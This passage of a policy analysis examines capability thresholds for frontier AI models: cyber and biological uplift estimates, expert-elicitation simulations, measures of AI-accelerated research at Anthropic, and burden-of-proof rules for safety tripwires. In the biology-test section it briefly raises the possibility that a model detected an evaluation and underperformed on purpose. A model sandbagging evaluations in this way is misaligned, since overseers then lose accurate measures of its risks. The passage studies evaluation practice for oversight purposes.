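The formula is more useful for working out how strong the safeguards must be for a model of given capability. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public interface. They assume a factor of 2 for a model whose weights anyone can download, about 0.6 or slightly less for an interface with safety filters, and close to zero for a model used only inside the company.

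To reduce the added harm from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, the safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level with public access. That target ranges from about 7% down to 0.7% across the interval for the baseline. A company could try to meet it by offering the model only to vetted customers. Under the assumed factors, that would leave $0.32 billion in added harm.

This verdict is much more fragile than the one about public access. It assumes that vetting leaves attackers who target large companies with only 0.9% of their exposure. If the figure were 5%, perhaps because criminals used front companies or stolen accounts, the total would be $1.05 billion. Anterola and colleagues have no source for the exposure factors and describe them as targets for auditors to check. An auditor would need to know, for instance, how often false identities pass vetting and how often users get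 around the model's refusals.

### Why the method stalls in biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars, so they don't have to put a dollar value on a life. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. Acquisition and delivery each have several possible routes, so assuming only one route for either would underestimate the chance of success.

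Language models help most with information, so they mainly affect planning and parts of enhancement. The other stages depend more on materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains in planning may therefore add little to the overall risk, though automated laboratories and AI tools for biological design are starting to weaken the physical barriers.

The arithmetic only partly supports this reassurance. If a hypothetical attack has three stages with success probabilities of 50%, 2% and 10%, its overall chance of success is 0.1%. Making the first stage certain doubles that chance, just as doubling either of the other probabilities would. But the first probability can only double, while the second could increase 50-fold. A small chance can still matter when the harm is enormous. With ten attempts a year and 100,000 deaths per success, going from 0.1% to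 0.2% means another 1,000 expected deaths a year.

Evaluators would need values for the formula's terms to turn it into a cutoff, and the historical record has almost none. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times for anyone to estimate *N*, check a value of *P* against observed attacks, or average the harm of past successes. Experts can estimate how likely a hypothetical novice would be to complete a stage, but no data can show whether they are right. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a bad estimate will eventually conflict with breach reports and insurance claims.

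The method also needs a test that still has room at the top, that people outside one company have validated, and that covers the whole chain. Anterola and colleagues found none:

| Test | Room at the top | Validation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes: the best models score about 52%, experts about 22% | Several companies use it | Enhancement |
| Long written questions on biological threats | No | OpenAI built it with an outside firm | Planning |
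| OpenAI's troubleshooting benchmark | Yes | OpenAI and an outside firm only | Enhancement and preparation |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Not a benchmark | Anthropic only | Most of the chain, in the laboratory |

The trials with experts come closest to what the method needs, but their results are hard to interpret. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on their protocols as people without it. Those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just under the signal level of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be noise. The dip could also have occurred because the newer model detected the test and gave less help than it could.

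Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a possible future cutoff. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates many times over. The cutoff would be crossed if the 90th percentile of the results showed success at least, say, twice as likely as without AI, so a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would be enough. The increase would also have to come mainly from acquisition, preparation and delivery. Nobody has yet published estimates for those stages that meet Anterola and colleagues' requirements. They regard this gap as itself a finding, because it shows researchers what to measure next.

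### Expert estimates and simulation

Murray and colleagues have linked benchmark scores to estimates of risk for one kind of cyberattack, a link that biology lacks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers ranked the tasks in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. They then asked the experts how many criminals would try the attack, and how likely each step would be to succeed, if a model could solve every task up to a given one.

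For each question, experts gave their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again on their own. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of difficulty, so the researchers used human experts for only one of their nine scenarios. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

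They combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Each run uses only one expert's answers because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect them to do more damage, and mixing answers from different experts would lose that connection.

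The result is a distribution of losses, so a regulator can limit the chance of a very large loss as well as the average loss. Suppose that at some test score, 90% of simulations give an added loss of $0.2 billion and 10% give $6 billion. The average is $0.78 billion, which is under a $1 billion limit, but there is a 10% chance of a loss six times that limit. A regulator who wanted that chance below 5% would need a lower cutoff. The human experts' estimates were lopsided in the same way, with a few very high values pulling the average above the middle half of the results. Anterola and colleagues skipped the simulations, so each of their totals is a single figure.

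Murray and colleagues ran their simulations on a Bayesian network, a diagram that links quantities with arrows to show which depend on which. In their network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage, and from those to the yearly loss. Entering a new score updates everything that depends on it. Jackson and colleagues recommend such networks for cyber thresholds because they can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion. An analyst can also work backwards from a large loss to its most likely causes, or vary one input at a time to see which affects the result most.

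These networks can also be updated with new data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a small set of observations, larger for a more confident expert. If an expert's estimate of 20% counts as two successes in ten attempts, and investigators then record 15 successes in 30 real attempts, the new estimate is 17 out of 40, or 42.5%. The original guess matters less as real cases accumulate, but in biology the estimate would still rest entirely on the guess.

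But someone has to keep the network up to date, revising its structure as well as its numbers. The benchmarks also become outdated. By July 2026 the best models were scoring about 93% on Cybench, and Anterola and colleagues had ruled it out as saturated. Even a carefully estimated link between Cybench scores and harm can no longer provide a cutoff for the newest models.

### Exposed assumptions or false precision

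Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Companies' existing tripwires don't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Jackson and colleagues add that words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave a threshold open to interpretation, so it could shift as models improve.

The cyber calculation supports this argument because it reveals two problems that a threshold defined only as "significant help" would have hidden. Anterola and colleagues published every input, so anyone can find that their formula gives no cutoff. Readers can also see that two estimates of the same quantity disagree. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a network attack gives an 8.4% chance of success, while the simulated attack gave 60%. Anterola and colleagues point out this sevenfold gap but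 don't resolve it.

The objection is that a figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement even though most of its inputs were assumed. Jackson and colleagues warn that single figures can seem more precise than they are, and prefer ranges of probability. Ranges can also mislead, because they cover only the uncertainties that someone put into the model, and the experts behind them may all be wrong in the same direction. In Murray and colleagues' study, one expert's estimate for a world with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted increases in total risk that could be more than ten times as large as those the simulated experts predicted. The simulated experts were also more certain of their answers.

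Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think the results can help set priorities. The results may not be reliable enough even for that in the nine scenarios without human experts. In two of them, access to current AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers, but they also gave much narrower ranges than the original baseline, which by itself lowered the average. A defender who relied on those results could put too little effort into stopping espionage or ransomware against large companies.

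How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. In the cyber case, a regulator can be wrong about the baseline by a factor of ten and still reach the same conclusion about public access. For vetted customers, the conclusion depends on one exposure factor that hasn't been measured, so a regulator should ask for an audit before relying on it.

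## Cutoffs on the rate of AI progress

Some tripwires concern AI that speeds up AI research. If new models arrive faster, defences built against one generation may not work against the next, and developers may understand each new model less well. Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for such AI on the pace of progress because they think nobody can yet model how faster research could lead to harm, as nothing like it has happened before.

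Fast progress alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Measuring AI's contribution requires comparing actual progress with what it would have been without AI's help. Nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI, because no otherwise identical company does the same research without it.

### What the three companies wrote

Anthropic's wording from April 2026 has two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" compared with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, effective compute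 would grow 9-fold that year and 81-fold in a doubled year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling that input doesn't necessarily double progress.

OpenAI's threshold, from April 2025, requires a much faster pace. A model crosses it if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace must last for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, gives no number. It applies once developers have used a model to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

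Anterola and colleagues argue that the first two thresholds can amount to the same thing if "several months" means three. Three months at five times the normal pace produce 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the normal pace produces 24, so both end 12 months ahead of the normal pace. They propose the faster version, five times the normal pace for at least three months, as a minimum that all three companies could accept.

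However, the two thresholds are equivalent only in that total. A company that advanced steadily at twice the usual pace for three years would gain three extra years of progress without reaching the fivefold threshold.

### Working out the rate

Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, but shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the ratio of two rates. To use this ratio, however, they must assume that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

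The rate of improvement between two of a company's leading models is

*r* = (*C*<sub>new</sub> − *C*<sub>old</sub>) / (*t*<sub>new</sub> − *t*<sub>old</sub>),

where *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date. Evaluators divide *r* by *r*<sub>0</sub>, the company's rate in a baseline period. The alarm sounds if the ratio is at least 5 and the models came out at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, evaluators go back to an earlier one. The baseline period has to stay fixed. If it kept taking in new models, the baseline would steepen as progress accelerated, and the ratio might never reach the cutoff.

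Anterola and colleagues try this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index and came out on April 7, 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had appeared only two months earlier, so they compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before it:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.

The baseline is the gain from Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138), released 357 days apart, which works out to 16.4 points a year. The ratio to this baseline is 2.66, well below the proposed cutoff of 5 but above the factor of 2 in Anthropic's own policy.

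### How far the ratio can move

The ratio depends on only four scores, which Anterola and colleagues took from a PDF and describe as somewhat imprecise. If each score could be wrong by up to 2 points, a figure chosen here for illustration, errors in the two newer scores alone could put the ratio anywhere from 2.0 to 3.3. Errors in all four could put it anywhere from 1.6 to 4.4, which is low enough to fall below 2 but not high enough to reach 5. Independent errors would partly cancel. If 2 points is instead the typical error, the ratio is typically off by about 0.5 from errors in the newer pair alone, or 0.7 from errors in all four.

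The choice of models matters at least as much:

| Models compared | Recent rate (points a year) | Baseline rate (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published calculation | 43.6 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.6 replaces Opus 4.5 as the earlier model | 53.9 | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| Baseline runs from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5 | 43.6 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Baseline runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 43.6 | 9.4 | 4.7 |

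Anterola and colleagues calculated the first two rows, and the other two can be calculated from their scores and the release dates. In the last row, Mythos Preview comes close to the cutoff of 5, although its score has not changed. Opus 4.5 was only 7 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet after nine months, and a 6-point gap would have put the ratio above 5.

OpenAI uses 2024 as its baseline, while Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024 until version 3.0. A longer period gives a more precise trend, but if progress was already speeding up during those years, it also makes the baseline slower, so the alarm goes off earlier.

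Another weakness of the second row is that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out only 61 days apart, so the same 2-point errors in their scores could put the ratio anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8. A minimum gap of three months limits this noise. A longer minimum would limit it further but make evaluators wait longer for a result.

Even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't show whether one large jump was the start of a faster trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd cautioned that Mythos was a single data point. He suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to repeat, could explain the jump. To tell the difference, evaluators need data on more models, including ones the company hasn't released, and records of what went into them.

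### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR obtained that kind of data when its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to METR's account, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 staff.

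Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data. It also had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential information could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

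The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate is lower than the 2.66 that Anterola and colleagues got from a few models around one large jump, though the interval includes 2.66.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than its benchmark estimate. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Members of the team disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

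The wider range makes sense because a confidence interval covers only the noise in one analysis, and other analyses were possible. Bot Mutiny reports that different choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

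The benchmark figure could also be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if automation has begun to speed up research further.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but says that share is very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

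Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in informal Slack polls, where people using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

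The second reason can account for much of the gap by itself. Suppose half the time on a research project is spent on staff work and half on waiting for experiments to run. If staff work becomes 12 times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project takes 54% of the original time. The researchers could be right about their own productivity, and the company's research would still progress only 1.8 times as fast.

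### Whether Anthropic crossed its own line

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

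METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on July 15 may plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold. It also agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of the investigators at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. She wrote that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

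Whether she is right depends partly on how Anthropic's wording is read. The first condition in the April policy compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI contributions, while METR's factor of about 2 is relative to the past pace. If other causes have also sped up research, the pace without AI would now be above the old trend, and AI's own effect would be less than a doubling.

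METR's estimates allow a rough conversion. Let *s* be the current pace as a multiple of the past trend, and let *f* be the share of the increase that AI explains. Without AI, the pace would be 1 + (1 − *f*)(*s* − 1), so the ratio that Anthropic's first condition strictly calls for is

*s* / [1 + (1 − *f*)(*s* − 1)].

| Current pace compared with past trend | AI's share of the increase | Pace without AI | Current pace compared with pace without AI |
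|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

On this strict reading, METR's central estimates put Anthropic at about 1.7, below the cutoff of 2. The conversion assumes that AI did not contribute to the past trend, which is not quite true, since researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025. For the estimate to reach 2, AI would have to have been speeding up progress by about 25% during the baseline period.

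But the strict reading makes the second condition nearly redundant, because the first would already have removed every cause except AI. The conditions fit together better if the first means a doubling of the past trend and the second deals with the cause. On that looser reading, METR's central estimate is at the first condition's cutoff, and a share of 80% would satisfy the second. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic *expects*, so the threshold can apply before the company has a full year of data.

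Cotra's conclusion is therefore reasonable on the looser reading, but METR's evidence doesn't establish it. The estimate could easily be below 2, and most of the evidence that might narrow it is redacted. The evidence is much less ambiguous under the other companies' wording, since a factor of about 2 is far below OpenAI's fivefold pace and would arguably count as substantial acceleration under Google DeepMind's wording.

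Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, wrote on November 5 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood in relation to its scaling policy. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a financial interest in how investors and regulators would interpret that analysis.

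Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress deserves extra safeguards whatever its cause, since it makes cyberattacks and biological weapons harder to prepare for. To help determine whether AI is the cause, they suggest looking for a matching acceleration on benchmarks of AI research skill, or for a jump in training or experimental compute that would explain the progress without AI.

That is a good argument for responding to speed alone, but the cause still affects which response makes sense. A large one-time purchase of compute can speed up progress temporarily, but if better models are producing better models, the pace may keep rising. Anthropic's policy gives this possibility as the reason for its second condition.

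### Unreleased models and late alarms

Outsiders usually learn of a model when the company releases it, and the company may have been using it for months by then. METR's study included three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026, and including them changed the result. The document Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. Mowshowitz argues that with public models alone, one could still have made a case for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

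Companies also have some control over the ratio because they choose when to release their models. If Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back for another 45 days, with the same score, the ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to just below 2. A company might delay a model to avoid an alarm or to finish safety tests, and the measured rate of progress would fall either way. The delay would also shorten the gap before the next model, which would tend to raise the next ratio. Anterola and colleagues would ideally date each model from when staff could first use it, and they suggest external audits in case companies hold models back.

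Using internal dates would trigger the alarm earlier, but the measure would still capture only past progress. Researchers develop a new model without its help, so its score can reflect only how much earlier models helped. If the new model is a better research assistant, progress will already be faster than the measured rate by the time evaluators finish the measurement.

Anterola and colleagues call this feature conservative and count it as a reason for every company to accept the threshold. It is conservative in that it makes false alarms less likely, but it also delays real ones. By the time a fivefold pace has lasted for the required three months, the company has already made as much progress as it would ordinarily make in 15 months.

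### Measuring research automation directly

Evaluators could get earlier evidence by looking at the research itself. The records that METR examined at Anthropic include several candidates, each of which is easier to observe than a counterfactual rate of progress:

| Indicator | What a rise could show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Models can do more of the work | Staff may not use the ability, and set tasks leave out the choice of what to study |
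| Code written and merged | AI is increasing output | The extra code may be longer, worse or less important |
| Spending on AI agents | Staff are delegating more | Agents can use a great deal of compute on work of little value |
| Staff estimates of their own speed | AI saves people time | People have to guess how they would have done without it |
| Research contributions made without human help | AI is starting to replace researchers | Someone has to judge how much each contribution mattered |

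Staff told METR that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting people, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

These indicators don't measure progress, so they can't replace the rate. They are most useful for working out why the rate changed. If scores on the capabilities index start rising faster while AI agents take over more of the research, AI is a more credible cause than if only the compute budget had grown. The indicators could also give an early warning, before there are enough new models to calculate a trend.

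A randomised trial in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it would give the best evidence of AI's effect. METR has run such trials with software developers, but METR (2026) reported in February that its latest data was unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They probably included the people who benefited most from it, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. These problems make it harder to compare work done with and without AI, and companies are now writing thresholds that depend on that comparison.

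Another possible indicator is the share of research that AI can do by itself. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to this share. If AI did half the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be twice as fast. At 80% it would be five times as fast, and at 90% ten times. Waiting for experiments would lower the real figures, but research could still speed up sharply near the end even if the share rose steadily. In this simplified case, a cutoff of 90% would be reached only after research had passed both Anthropic's factor of 2 and OpenAI's factor of 5.

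## Inconclusive results and the burden of proof

METR's best estimate for Anthropic's rate of progress fell almost exactly on the company's cutoff of 2, with plausible values on both sides. Evaluators should expect unclear results like this near a threshold, and a tripwire needs a rule for handling them. Without such a rule, a developer has to decide what an unclear result means after seeing it, when the developer already knows which answer would be convenient.

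### Proof of danger and proof of safety

A developer can require proof of danger and respond only when the evidence shows that a model is over the threshold, or require proof of safety and respond unless the evidence shows that the model is under it.

Suppose the cutoff is an uplift of 2, meaning that people with the model score twice as high as people without it. A trial finds an uplift of 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.5. Because the interval extends on both sides of the cutoff, the trial hasn't shown that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. With the same result, a developer that requires proof of danger releases the model as planned, while one that requires proof of safety adds safeguards.

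Requiring proof of danger keeps false alarms rare, and requiring proof of safety keeps misses rare. In each case, the frequency of the other error depends on the size of the trial. These are the chances for two other invented models, one well over the cutoff and one well under it:

| Rule and error | Trial as above | Four times as many participants |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger: misses a model with a true uplift of 2.5 | 73% | 24% |
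| Proof of safety: false alarm for a model with a true uplift of 1.5 | 59% | 7% |

The burden of proof therefore affects how carefully a developer will want to test. A small, noisy trial helps a developer that hopes to avoid the tripwire's response if danger must be proved, but hurts it if safety must be proved.

The low action point for catastrophic risks favours proof of safety. If the trial were the only evidence, the chance that the true uplift exceeds 2 would be about 26%, far above an action point of 1%. But proof of safety can become impossible to provide. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its next thresholds was becoming harder, partly because the model was scoring high on the rule-out tests. Once every new model scores high on those tests, a developer that requires proof of safety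 has to respond to each one until someone builds a harder test.

Some of Anthropic's tests have two cutoffs. On its long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the need for stronger safeguards, a score above 80% indicated that they were needed, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed. Evaluators can then gather more evidence, but if that is also unclear, the developer still has to choose a rule for deciding whether to apply the safeguards.

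### Two trials, two burdens

Anthropic has published uplift figures for Claude Opus 4 from two trials, and they are easy to confuse. The 2.53 figure in the model's system card is for planning by a hypothetical attacker, while the 1.82 figure that Anterola and colleagues cite is for help for experts.

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had Opus 4, an uplift of about 2.5 times. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The result was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger.

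The margins of error support that caution. Both averages have a margin of 13 percentage points. The interval for the uplift runs from about 1.4 to 4.4 if those are 95% margins, or from about 1.8 to 3.6 if they are standard deviations in groups of nine, and both intervals include 2.8.

Anthropic used the trial with experts to test whether a model could raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. It asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and its grading scheme. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic said it would treat an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, as an important signal. A single critical failure would probably ruin the protocol.

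Opus 4.5 came close on uplift, at 1.97, but its users still averaged 5.8 critical failures. According to the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, only ten people were in the group with the model and eleven in the control group. The group with the model averaged 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies an average of about 0.339 for the control group. If the control group had averaged 0.334, the uplift would have been 2.

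Anthropic's write-up gives no confidence interval for the ratio of 1.97. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.1, a figure assumed here for illustration, the interval would run from about 1.6 to 2.4. To exclude 2, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.01, which is hardly possible when people work alone for days. The result is therefore good evidence that the true uplift is near 2, but almost no evidence about whether it is above or below 2.

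Other details of the trial matter more than the missing 0.03. The Opus 4.5 groups had four days, while the Opus 4 groups had two. Anthropic compared each group with its own control, but extra time may not help people with and without a model equally. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 also gives a lower score for people using Opus 4.5, 0.61 instead of 0.668. If the control group's score stayed the same, the uplift would be 1.8.

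The uplift ratio also has a ceiling because the scores have a maximum. With a control group score of 0.339, even perfect protocols would give an uplift of only 2.95. If better websites or more time raised the control group's score above 0.5, no model could reach an uplift of 2, however dangerous its help. The count of critical failures doesn't have this flaw, which is a reason to give it more weight.

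Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold for state programmes, though it acknowledged that the case for this was "less clear" than it would have liked. It had good reasons for that conclusion, since the protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail. But six months earlier it had treated a result under the line as a warning because it couldn't prove safety, and this time it did not, although the proof was again incomplete.

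### Checking only the alarms

How evaluators handle doubtful answers can also shift the burden of proof. Opus 4.5 reached Anthropic's cutoffs on automated tests of AI research, in one case scoring 0.604 against a cutoff of 0.6. Anthropic turned to a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could become such a replacement within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five, found that each either had misunderstood the question or became more pessimistic on reflection, and then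 reported the result as 0 out of 16.

Clarifying odd answers is reasonable, but Anthropic describes doing so only with people who had said yes. Rechecking only the yes answers can remove false alarms but can't uncover a miss. If Anthropic had also questioned the other eleven, some of them might have changed their answers to yes.

Despite the zero, Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" and decided to publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. It had already committed to writing such reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it could follow its policy without settling difficult cases. This applies a proof-of-safety standard in practice, and it works well when the response takes as little effort as writing a report.

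### Precautionary alarms

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which are stronger safeguards against misuse and theft, for Opus 4. This was an early case of a company responding because it couldn't rule out danger. The evidence beyond the planning trial was mixed. The model scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the upper cutoff of 0.80, and 0.72 on the other, between the lower and upper cutoffs. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of Anthropic's cutoff of 27.

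Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's description of its decision on Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional" and asks whether the evaluations supported that decision. The evaluations didn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous, but they didn't have to under a standard that requires proof of safety.

OpenAI has made similar decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High for biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. The system cards for both describe these decisions as precautions taken without definitive evidence that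 the model had reached the High level.

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra, according to Reuters. Under the framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model can reach that level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level.

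The later evidence differs between these cases:

- **Astra.** By OpenAI's own judgement, the precautionary alarm was correct, and it came 25 days before the firm conclusion. OpenAI made both judgements.
- **GPT-5.3-Codex.** No published result settles whether it was over the line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a full simulated attack on a corporate network two months later, so if the February alarm was false, it was probably only a little early.
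- **Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent.** The closest evidence is Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which used models from about the same time.

Whether the alarms for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were false depends on the burden of proof. The trial found no significant benefit for novices but couldn't rule out a large one, so someone who requires proof of danger can call both alarms false, while someone who requires proof of safety can't. In April 2026 Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview, a better model, had passed the threshold for known weapons, and it kept the safeguards on.

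Once a model has safeguards, it is hard to tell whether it needed them, because nobody sees what would have happened without them. Evaluators could run newer and larger trials on old models with their safeguards removed. That would show whether the early alarms were false, and how often precaution leads to unnecessary safeguards.

### Lines that moved

Anthropic changed the critical-failure line in the expert trial between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An average below 4.5 had been the signal, and after further analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic lowered it to 1.8. It argued that the new line better reflects the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex protocol in a laboratory. Scoring each model against both lines shows the effect:

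| Model that participants used | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Signal under old line (4.5) | Signal under new line (1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | Yes | No |

(The Opus 4.5 figure is the one in Anthropic's later cards.) Mythos Preview would have set off the old signal two months after Anthropic replaced it.

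There is a good case for the change. If one critical failure ruins a protocol, an average of 4.3 means that most of the protocols wouldn't work, and none of the twelve people using Mythos Preview produced a complete one. Anthropic also changed the threshold when Opus 4.6 was far from triggering either version, so the change didn't alter that model's result. And 4.3 is so close to 4.5 that, with twelve participants, the old signal would have been as inconclusive as an uplift of 1.97.

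The new threshold is very demanding, however, because the *average* participant would have to do better than the best participant in the Mythos Preview group, whose protocol had two critical failures. A model might already give the most skilled users considerable help before reaching that threshold. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, doesn't list the trial among its biology tests.

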